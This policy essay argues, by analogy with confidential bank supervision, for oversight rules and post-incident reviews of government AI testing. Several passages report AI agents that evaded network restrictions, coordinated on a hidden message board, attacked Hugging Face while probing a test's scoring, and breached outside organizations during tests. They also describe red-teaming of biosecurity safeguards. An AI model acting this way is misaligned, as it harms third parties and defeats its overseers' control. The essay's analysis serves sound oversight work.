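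The British testing was slower and deeper. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. It let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. It also switched off some defenses, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could work faster.

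The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed products, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters, and the testers then attacked the new version. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI could not have disclosed these flaws, because it did not know about them. It was candid in showing the testers how its defenses worked, which let them find the flaws. This suggests that candor in AI testing depends largely on how deep the testers' access is. A developer has good reason to want the designs of its safeguards kept from competitors and attackers indefinitely, but that does not require the testers to hide whether the safeguards worked.

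The exchange took place while both governments were publishing some of their findings. The evidence is OpenAI's own account of its good behavior, and the company had no obligation to mention any report it had ignored. The testers gave no fuller account, and in September 2025 both NIST (2025) and UK AISI referred readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details. Still, in this episode a private warning led to a quick repair without permanent secrecy.

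### Leniency in aviation

Under 14 CFR part 193, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can promise to withhold safety information that airlines and others volunteer, if disclosure would discourage them from providing it. The regulation is based on the assumption, which Ginsburg also made, that secrecy encourages candor.

But aviation offers pilots some protection from punishment as well as secrecy. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. If the pilot files the report within ten days and has a clean recent record, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, even if it finds a violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots found unfit to fly.

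NASA removes identifying details from the reports and puts many of them in a database that anyone can search. Pilots know that strangers may read about their mistakes, but they can still report them because nobody learns their names and they are unlikely to be punished. The content need not be secret in this system, and the leniency looks at least as important as the confidentiality. But pilots get both protections together, so we cannot tell from the number of reports how much each contributes.

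AI testing can borrow only part of this. There are so few AI developers that removing their names would not hide them for long. Leniency is easier to copy. The government could promise that a developer which reports a dangerous capability before release will get time to fix it and won't be penalized for having built it. The promise would have to exclude permission to release the model unfixed. Berlin's regulator gets honest answers by letting some weak banks carry on as they are, and doing the same for AI would mean letting a developer release a dangerous model because it admitted the danger.

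### What secrecy can draw out

The table sorts the information testers want by what would plausibly get a developer to share it. The OpenAI case directly supports only the second and third rows, and the fourth depends mostly on the reasoning about banks.

| Information | What would plausibly bring it out |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model with its safeguards removed | An agreement that offers useful testing; the British case suggests it can allow publication of results |
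| Designs of safeguards and internal policies | Lasting confidentiality |
| A flaw the developer has not yet repaired | Confidentiality until the repair |
| Engineers' early doubts | Secrecy about who raised them, and no penalty for raising them |
| Serious incidents, models in secret internal use, and test results that could delay a release | A legal duty to report, with penalties for false answers |

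Secrecy does little for the last row because the developer fears more than publicity. Suppose its own tests show, a week before a launch, that a model can do something officials might consider intolerable. Telling the government could stop the launch even if the public never found out, so the company has nearly as much reason to keep quiet under a secret program as under an open one. A model that the developer uses only internally raises a similar problem, since officials cannot ask about something they do not know exists.

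Legislators can require developers to be candid. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that give misleading answers. In the United States, OpenAI has written about working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, so at least one large developer does not insist on a purely voluntary system.

A duty to submit models for testing would also remove one reason for keeping the results secret, because American testers would no longer need to offer confidentiality in exchange for access. Bank examinations are both compulsory and confidential, so Congress could choose the same arrangement for AI. But the case for secrecy would then depend on the risk that attackers would use the findings, the need to protect trade secrets, or the hope that engineers will mention worries that testers haven't asked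 about.

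## Can legislators and the public check the testers?

Secrecy hides the testers' mistakes as well as the developers'. If officials go easy on a company or run a test badly, people who read only the officials' public statements won't find out. Bank examination poses the same problem, and Congress dealt with it by letting some outsiders read the confidential material.

### Who can see behind bank secrecy

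The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) limit what agencies must give the public, but under 5 U.S.C. 552(d) they are "not authority to withhold information from Congress." If a committee asks the OCC for a bank's examination report, the OCC cannot refuse by citing Exemption 8, which covers bank examinations. Section 552(d) doesn't force the OCC to hand over the report, though, so the committee has to rely on its subpoena power and its influence over the agency's budget and legal powers.

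The Justice Department has long read "Congress" in this clause to mean either house or a committee acting through its chair. It treats a request from an individual member much like one from any citizen. The majority party chooses the chairs, so a minority member who suspects that supervisors have done something wrong usually has to persuade the chair or write a letter with no guarantee of success.

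A committee also has to know what to ask for, and the bank would often be the best source. But a bank is not allowed to tell Congress about its examination, a rule Senator Hagerty wants to change. In her 2025 testimony, Tahyar called it an "open question" how Congress can oversee supervisors whose work is mostly confidential.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has more time and expertise than a congressional committee. Under 31 U.S.C. 714, it audits the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC. These agencies must show GAO their records, including examiners' working papers and letters and enough examination reports for a statistically meaningful sample. GAO can therefore compare what examiners noticed with what they told the bank.

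The same law protects the banks. GAO staff need the agency's written consent to inspect an open bank on site, and they may not disclose information that identifies such a bank. GAO might report, without naming the banks, that examiners let several of them ignore repeated warnings. Depositors could not act on that finding, but Congress could use it to demand better supervision. GAO can only recommend changes, so the effect of its reports depends largely on whether anyone in Congress follows up.

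Inspectors general are another check. They investigate agencies from the inside and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Treasury's inspector general covers the OCC, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each have their own. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, the inspector general must review how the agency supervised the bank, as happened after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

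Inspectors general are not fully independent. The chair of the Federal Reserve appoints the official who reviews the Federal Reserve, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Tahyar said that the mandatory reviews typically find serious mistakes by supervisors as well as by managers. That is worrying, but reviews are required only after a bank fails, so they are weak evidence about supervision in general.

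Academic research could fill this gap, but most researchers can't see the reports, even very old ones. Tahyar told the House subcommittee that there is no overall study of whether supervision works. Some researchers have had access to confidential supervisory information (CSI), but others can't check or repeat their work. Tahyar also criticized the destruction of very old examination reports, which a historian had called a "tragedy", because it prevents research on how well supervision worked. She suggested releasing reports that are at least 35 years old. The FDIC and OCC have proposed a shorter limit of 25 years, but reports that have already been destroyed can't be released.

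### Which of these checks apply to CAISI

CAISI, the American testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, so congressional committees can summon its officials, the department's inspector general can read its files, and GAO can audit it under its general powers.

In the opinion piece *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the June order did not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gave GAO no role. The missing summary is a real gap, because Congress may never learn that there is something to ask about. The lack of a role for GAO matters less, because GAO's powers come from statutes and an executive order cannot take them away.

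If an agency withholds records, GAO can sue, but not over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The President or his budget director can also block a suit by certifying that FOIA would allow the agency to withhold the records as internal deliberations and that releasing them would substantially impair the government's work. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the White House testing framework covers, so the foreign intelligence exception could easily apply to a dispute over the framework's records. In 2002 GAO sued for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case. Congress confirmed in 2017 that GAO may bring such suits.

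The table compares the checks on bank supervisors with those on CAISI and on the review that the White House framework set up.

| Check | Bank supervisors | CAISI | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Can demand examination reports | Can demand test findings | Can demand them, but classified findings would reach few members and staff |
| GAO | Audits under a law written for bank supervisors; may not name open banks | Can audit under its general powers | Can audit, but cannot sue for records of designated foreign intelligence activities |
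| Inspector general | Must review supervision after a costly failure | The Commerce Department's can investigate; no event requires a review | The NSA and the Treasury have one; the Office of the National Cyber Director does not |
| FOIA requests | Exemption 8 covers almost everything | The agency must justify each refusal under other exemptions | The same, but the President's closest staff are outside FOIA |

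On paper, CAISI's overseers have much the same access as those who watch bank supervisors, but no one is required to use it. Congress has ordered reviews of bank supervision by statute, whereas CAISI had no statute of its own in mid-2026. Transformer reported in July that the law did not set out any of CAISI's responsibilities, including its agreements with developers.

In June, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to change that. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its usual budget. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. The House then went into recess until after the November elections, and the Associated Press's November 8 account of the center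 did not mention any new statute.

A statute requiring publication would help, though officials can disregard one. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office is legally required to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. In 2026 it removed all its public reports from its website and put them behind a login for holders of a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could at least cite the law when they demanded an explanation, whereas members of Congress who complained about CAISI's reports had no such law.

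### The questions of August 2026

Complaints had begun by the end of June, when Senator Ted Budd's office released his letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He did not ask why they had stopped it from publishing, and he set no deadline for a reply.

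MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the five Democratic senators who wrote on August 3 gave the administration 30 days to reply and wanted a lasting process set by statute. Their letter focused on restrictions such as those on Anthropic's models rather than on CAISI's reports.

In a letter dated August 13, Representative Ro Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports. He also asked the Commerce Secretary to explain why CAISI's May announcement was removed from the web and why two of the center's directors were ousted, and he set a deadline of September 1. It is unclear whether he got a reply. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

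Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was not total. In July, CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the result appeared on NIST's website. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. So a critical report on a Chinese model came out while officials were withholding reports on American ones. The difference may be justified, since anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, as with DeepSeek's models. But when officials choose which findings to publish and give no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether security or favoritism explains the choice.

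None of these letters legally required an answer. Khanna was the senior Democrat on a House committee that Republicans controlled, so he could not issue a subpoena. Budd belonged to the Senate majority but wrote as an individual member. A committee chair in the Congress that takes office in January 2027 could subpoena answers to the same questions.

In September Congress paid more attention to developers than to testers. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to pass AI legislation quickly and wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* noted that the House was about to leave for recess a day early. The representatives'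 objection applies equally to a government that chooses which of its findings to publish.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

When Congress gets no answer, a member of the public can ask for records under FOIA and sue if the agency refuses. Protect Democracy sent requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It received no documents, so it sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to move faster.

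Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that delay would make the records worthless. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and officials presumably apply the framework to each one, so several more models would come out before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The complaint also linked the case to a vote in Congress. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws, depends on companies' legal protections, which were due to expire on September 30. Congress had to decide whether to renew those protections without seeing the program's terms.

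The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the program. To avoid asking for secrets, it did not request the classified benchmarks or the thresholds at which the framework applies. It inferred that the framework was not classified because the White House official had refused to "broadcast" unclassified material.

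On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report that narrowed the request to four categories of records. Agreements like this usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will respond, but the agency can still claim exemptions. The government did so on October 30 and refused to release any of the records, The Information reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government claimed in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase close to the official test for top-secret material.

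The only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May, which included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government withheld the draft as internal advice. The index lists no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request asked for those terms.

A court can overturn the government's refusal. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated FOIA case, a judge reviews an agency's refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify using them. The judge can read the disputed records in private. But judges seldom overrule officials on what would harm national security. If Protect Democracy wins completely, the public will learn the rules of the review but not how any model performed, which would require a request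 for the findings.

### Could the government withhold a test finding?

If a journalist requested CAISI's final evaluation of an American model already on sale, the government would have to justify withholding it under the exemptions it cited against Protect Democracy. If CAISI were a bank regulator, Exemption 8 would cover the whole file.

Exemption 1, for classified records, would be the strongest. It would protect results from CAISI's classified testing environments or from questions that contain state secrets. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify a record after someone has requested it if a senior official is involved, but not to prevent embarrassment. An embarrassing result alone would therefore not be grounds for classifying an unclassified test of how easily hackers can manipulate a model.

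Exemption 3 depends on another statute, and the government has cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with officials. A developer's description of a security flaw might qualify, but CAISI's conclusion that a model gives good advice on growing a virus would be hard to fit under a law about cyber threats. The law's protections are also temporary, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

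Exemption 4, for confidential business information, applies only to what the government obtained from someone else. It should cover what a developer tells CAISI about its training methods or filter design, but it less clearly covers what the testers discover themselves. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Reserve's attempt to hide, under Exemption 4, which banks had borrowed from it in the financial crisis. The court reasoned that the Federal Reserve had created the information by making the loans and had not obtained it from the banks. A developer could argue that a test result, unlike a loan, reveals something about its product, and the courts might agree.

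Exemption 5, for internal deliberations, would cover drafts and messages between testers, which would give officials some of the freedom to speak frankly that defenders of secrecy want. A final report is much harder to protect, especially once CAISI has sent it to the developer. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged between the Interior Department and Indian tribes as internal because the tribes were pursuing their own interests, as an AI company would be.

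Officials must also release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so the journalist might get a report with the methods blacked out and the main result still visible. Final, unclassified findings that CAISI had already shared with the developer would be the hardest records to withhold. Congress could let officials withhold them by putting a confidentiality clause in a statute for CAISI, since Exemption 3 would then apply. It could instead use the same statute to require publication.

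### Testers who report to the White House

Overseers can only check findings that the testers were free to write, so some critics worry about the request that officials at the renamed center, CAISSI, report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press story of November 8 cited two anonymous former officials for its account of the arrangement. It did not name the office or give an example of an altered finding, so for now the concern is about what could happen.

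Oversight of the center would depend partly on which office directs it. The Office of the National Cyber Director handles FOIA requests, as its page *FOIA and Legal* explains, but FOIA does not cover the White House Office, a separate unit that includes the President's closest staff. If the center took instructions from the White House Office, its own records would remain open to requests, but messages kept only by a presidential aide would not. Presidents also often refuse to let close advisers testify before Congress, and the White House has no inspector general, so the people directing the center would be much harder to question than the Commerce Secretary.

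The center has few protections against pressure. In April the White House removed a new director days after his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In August the Commerce Department revised its policy on scientific integrity. According to a letter from Senator Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department dropped its commitment to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, along with a provision for independent review of scientific methods. Warren was mainly worried about the census and economic statistics, but in an October letter Senator Wyden's office (2026) listed NIST among the bodies that the public relies on for unbiased data. Since the center is part of NIST, the weaker policy presumably applies to its AI tests too.

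Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because distance from the White House has not served it well. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Hindustan Times reported that a White House national security memo that month mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

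The British example also suggests that testers can be close to government and still publish unflattering results. UK AISI does so even though its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and readers can compare what it publishes with what ministers claim. In the United States, officials have stopped most publication while drawing the testers closer, so if someone softened a finding, the public would have nothing to compare it with.

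### The least oversight that would work

Testers would be accountable for their secret findings if someone outside the administration knew about every test, could read any finding in full and could say publicly whether the testers had done honest work. Congress already has most of the powers it needs for this, but it has not required anyone to use them regularly.

Congress could start by requiring the center to send a list of all its tests every three months to the committees that oversee the Commerce Department and the NSA. The list would give each model's name, the date of the test, and whether the developer had received a report. Both the chair and the senior minority member of each committee should get the list, and either should be able to read the findings. Otherwise, a majority that wanted to protect its own President could leave the findings unread.

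GAO could then audit the findings once a year. With thousands of banks, it has to rely on samples, but samples are less useful when there are few tests. Suppose officials had softened 4 of 40 reports. If GAO chose 10 reports at random, it would have about a 30 percent chance of missing all four:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

If it chose 20, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. A small team could read all 40 reports, which would also avoid arguments about how the sample was drawn.

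To tell whether a report had been softened, GAO would need the testers' first draft and a log of every change that anyone outside the center requested, with that person's name and reason. The center would have to keep both for decades so that researchers could study whether the testing worked. GAO could leave the methods and, where necessary, the developers' names out of its public report, but it should disclose how many findings officials had changed and whether the evidence supported the changes.

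Developers might worry that committees would leak their secrets. GAO poses less of a risk, since its staff have worked under legal limits on what they may disclose about banks since 1978. But if auditors saw only the tests that took place, they would miss any that officials had canceled beforehand because they expected a bad result. The center's list would therefore also have to include tests that its staff proposed and someone turned down.

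## What should be released after an incident

Bank examination secrecy loosens when a bank fails. The failed bank's examination reports stay confidential by default, but a costly failure usually leads to an official investigation, and the supervising agency may publish some of its own files. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, observes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that outsiders rarely see how supervision works at any other time.

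A government that tests AI models in confidence could adopt the same exception. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in 2023, is the best case to study because officials published an unusual amount about it, partly by choice and partly because the law required it.

### The collapse and the April release

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

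On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on March 9 and another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve had supervised SVB jointly with California. On March 13 Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, asked for a review. Staff who had not directly supervised SVB read the files and internal messages, interviewed their colleagues and published a report on April 28. They cautioned in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. In a covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also wrote that supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough.

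On the same day the Federal Reserve released 25 documents, most of them confidential supervisory information. They included examination reports, rating letters and letters to the bank about particular weaknesses. No law required the Board to release them, but it explained that the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality, given the exceptional nature of the events. It removed examiners' names. For example, the sender's name is blacked out in a restricted letter that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) sent to SVB's chief financial officer.

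### Warnings given and not acted on

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which the Federal Reserve (2023) described as triple the average for similar banks. Twelve of them were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more urgent grade. The Federal Reserve listed each one with the date on which examiners told the bank about it:

| Subject | Open findings | Of which urgent | Oldest |
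|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls, including computer security | 20 | 10 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (having cash when depositors want it) | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Capital and lending | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |

The six liquidity findings were 16 months old when the depositors ran. They covered the bank's emergency funding plan and its internal stress tests, among other things. Examiners had therefore looked at the right risk, but they had paid much less attention to the losses on the bonds. Only one of the 31 findings dealt with interest rate risk, and it was about how the bank modeled that risk. Examiners sent it in November 2022, after most of the year's rate increases.

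The files also showed that supervisors backed down from an enforcement action against SVB. In February 2021 examiners told the bank that they were pursuing the action over its computer systems. They were preparing a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement in which a bank commits to fixing problems, but dropped it because they believed policymakers would not support it. The 25 released documents include a draft memorandum dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed.

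The secret ratings were more favorable than the letters. Examiners gave SVB an overall CAMELS rating of 2, the second-best score, in their 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports. They rated its liquidity 1, the best score, in all three, although in 2019 they also issued a finding about its liquidity management. They lowered the overall rating to 3 in an August 2022 letter about a review they had begun 11 months earlier, but still rated liquidity 2.

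If the ratings had been public, they would have reassured depositors until a few months before the run. The examiners' letters were a better guide to the bank's condition than the ratings. The Federal Reserve released both after the failure, so outsiders could compare what examiners had noticed with the ratings they had given.

### What the law required

The April release was voluntary, but the law required a later investigation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The rules for this inquiry, called a material loss review, date from 1991 and are in section 1831o(k) of title 12 of the U.S. Code.

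If a bank's estimated loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund exceeds $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has six months from when the loss becomes apparent to explain why the bank's problems were so costly, review the agency's supervision and recommend improvements. GAO reviews these reports and can also recommend improvements. For smaller losses, inspectors general decide every six months whether any failure was unusual enough to deserve a full review.

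The statute also overrides much of bank examination secrecy. If someone requests the report under FOIA, the agency may not redact it under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, or Exemption 8, which protects the results of bank examinations. It may remove trade secrets and the names of the bank's customers. The override covers only the inspector general's report, so the agency can still withhold the examination documents behind it.

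The FDIC estimated the loss from Silicon Valley Bank's failure at $20 billion in March 2023 and about $16.1 billion in May. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) came out on September 25, just under six months after the first estimate. It criticized supervisors for not adapting their approach as the bank grew, mishandling its transfer to the team for larger banks, and not looking closely enough at the effect of rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve Board agreed with all of the review's seven recommendations.

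The inspector general's report gives SVB's ratings year by year and describes the examiners' reasoning. The public would therefore have learned the main secrets even without the April release, but five months later and without the original documents. Signature Bank and First Republic, two large banks that the FDIC supervised, failed the same spring. The FDIC published reviews of its work, but Tarullo regrets that it did not release its primary documents. Whether the public could read the originals therefore depended on which agency had supervised the bank.

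The original documents were useful because the investigators disagreed. Barr's team concluded that looser rules adopted after 2018 and a less assertive approach to supervision had contributed to the failure. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, cited the released material to argue that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but about the wrong risks. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the inspector general criticized the supervisory staff more harshly than Barr's team had and did not blame a less assertive culture.

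Barr, Newell and Davis Polk all had something at stake. Barr led supervision at the agency he was judging, and his explanation put some of the blame on his predecessor. Newell and Davis Polk had reason to resist a return to tougher rules. Readers can check their accounts against the letters, which would be much harder if the agency had published only its own conclusions.

A material loss review is triggered by the cost to the insurance fund, so it can miss major bank failures. Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, collapsed in 2008 without costing the fund anything because JPMorgan Chase bought it and took on its deposits. Tarullo adds that most of the reviews concern small banks, since governments usually rescue large ones. A rule for AI incidents that counted only financial losses would probably miss a dangerous escape that someone stopped in time.

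### Would publication make the next examination less frank?

Opponents can argue that such releases make bankers and examiners everywhere more guarded, and courts have accepted this argument even for closed banks. The release also came while depositors were still withdrawing money from First Republic, which regulators closed on May 1, so it could have added to the panic that bank secrecy is meant to prevent.

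The timing is weak evidence for the objection. Tarullo calls First Republic's failure "a classic case of contagion" from the collapses in March, and depositors began withdrawing their money long before SVB's examination reports were public.

The effect of releasing records on candor is harder to test, but it is probably small. A banker who speaks to an examiner does not expect the bank to fail, and if it does, he will have more serious concerns than being quoted. Inspectors general have published details of the examinations of failed banks for more than three decades, so bankers and examiners already know that theirs could become public. And at SVB, secrecy before the failure did not lead examiners to give a frank rating.

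Examiners who expect a later review of who warned the bank might issue more warnings, since an examiner is safer from blame with 31 findings on file than with three. A long list is harder for a bank to act on, and Newell complained that SVB's examiners had not put their findings in order of priority. Reviewers can discourage padding the list by asking which findings the examiners treated as most important at the time, and whether they pressed the bank to fix them.

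### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

Two developers had serious incidents in 2026. In both, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside organizations' computers during tests. Neither company intended the break-ins. The table gives the dates.

| Incident | When the developer understood it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents evade network restrictions from May and attack Hugging Face on July 11–13 | Engineers saw some of the traffic in May; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16; OpenAI admitted its part by the end of July |
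| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organizations, in tests dating back to April | Late July, when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | After the first three came to light | Around September 9 |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) and a September report by Reuters.

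*Who Can Say No?* adds that OpenAI's engineers did not understand what the May traffic meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic found its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. The models had reached the internet from an environment run by a third party.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is nearly right, but Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI would have had some trouble keeping quiet. Anthropic's case supports the claim better. Nobody detected those break-ins when they happened, and without Anthropic's own search they might still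 be unknown.

A bank failure is public because the regulator closes the bank, and the loss to the insurance fund triggers a review. An AI incident may leave no visible trace, so a rule triggered by a public event would take effect too late or not at all.

The account of the incidents in *Who Can Say No?* gives no date on which OpenAI or Anthropic told a government about them, and neither do Freedman and Hadfield. Any incident reports that the companies sent to California would be confidential. A public review would need that date, because officials who knew weeks before the public have more to explain than officials who learned from the news.

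### Who investigated, and who let them in

Three reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI wrote one, and the others came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) shows why an outside reviewer is useful. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Early in August, Freedman and Hadfield had described the aim as stealing the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Hiding the answers better in the next test would not remove that motive.

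Neither nonprofit has legal power to demand a company's records, so OpenAI presumably let them see its logs. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but a company in its position could also refuse investigators or limit what they see. Bank inspectors general do not need permission from the bank or from the examiners whose work they judge.

On September 21 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created, published a brief on the attack. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel assesses scientific evidence but cannot compel a company to produce any. None of these investigators had a mandate to examine what governments had known about the models beforehand.

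### Had government testers examined the models?

Anadolu Agency identified the models in the first three break-ins as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. UK AISI had tested at least one of these, Mythos 5, and CAISI appears to have tested it too.

The public has seen little of the results beyond the British findings in Anthropic's system card. It is also unclear whether either body tested for the behavior that caused the incident. A tester might measure how well Mythos 5 writes attack code without checking whether it stays inside the test environment. If testers did check and were reassured, their conclusion would be comparable to SVB's score of 1 for liquidity, which would be a good reason to read their notes.

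The OpenAI case is less clear. Freedman and Hadfield say one model was already public and the other was still in testing, but they do not name them, so a reader cannot tell from their article whether a government had tested either. The secrecy of the White House review, which CBS News described, makes this harder to find out.

After SVB failed, people could read that examiners had planned an enforcement action, so they could ask why the examiners had dropped it. People who want to ask a similar question about Mythos 5 do not know what the testers told Anthropic, when, or how Anthropic replied.

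### A review rule for AI incidents

A government could adapt the material loss review to AI by settling in advance what starts a review, who conducts it, when it ends and which earlier findings it makes public. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar system for companies, in which a serious outcome, or credible evidence that a process had failed, would trigger a public review of the decision behind it. Reviewers would judge whether the decision-makers had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly would be defensible. The same standard would be fair to government testers, who will sometimes miss things despite careful work.

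The trigger should be a fact that officials cannot easily dispute, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems or causing death, serious injury or a large financial loss. Escapes that the developer contains within its own systems could go on a list that the reviewer checks every six months, as inspectors general do with smaller bank losses. The developer would have to report a triggering event within 72 hours of discovering it and regularly search its test records for such events.

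The rule should apply wherever the incident happens, including in tests the government runs. Anthropic's models escaped from an environment that belonged to someone else, and a government tester's own environment could fail in the same way. That is a strong reason not to let CAISI or UK AISI conduct the review.

In the United States, the inspector general of the department that tested the model could conduct the review. Inspectors general can read their department's files and subpoena documents from companies. They would need to hire technical help, perhaps from the nonprofits that OpenAI gave access in August. If the testing was run from an office that has no inspector general, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director, GAO could conduct the review instead. The reviewer would not punish anyone. The inspector general's report on SVB says it has no investigatory purpose, which probably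 makes it easier for staff to be frank about their mistakes.

Six months is too long for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI, METR and Redwood needed 37 days and Barr's team needed 46, so an independent reviewer should be able to finish in 120. If the rule had been in force in July 2026, the Hugging Face review would have run as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
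| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents carried out the attack |
| July 23 | Deadline for OpenAI to tell the reviewer |
| August 19 | The reviewer publishes the models' names and the date of every government test of them, or states that there were none |
| November 17 | The reviewer publishes its report and the earlier findings that bear on the attack |

By November 17, the public would know whether any tester had seen these models exceed their instructions before July. Testers can measure whether a model does this, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

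The review should release the findings about the kind of failure that occurred, along with any warnings to the developer, the developer's replies and the log of changes that officials outside the testing team requested. Findings on unrelated subjects could stay confidential. After a break-in, for example, the review would not have to release what testers had learned about a model's knowledge of viruses. The review should also withhold the names of junior staff, trade secrets and methods that still work against a model on sale. As under tiered disclosure, the reviewer would publish a withheld method once the developer had fixed the weakness.

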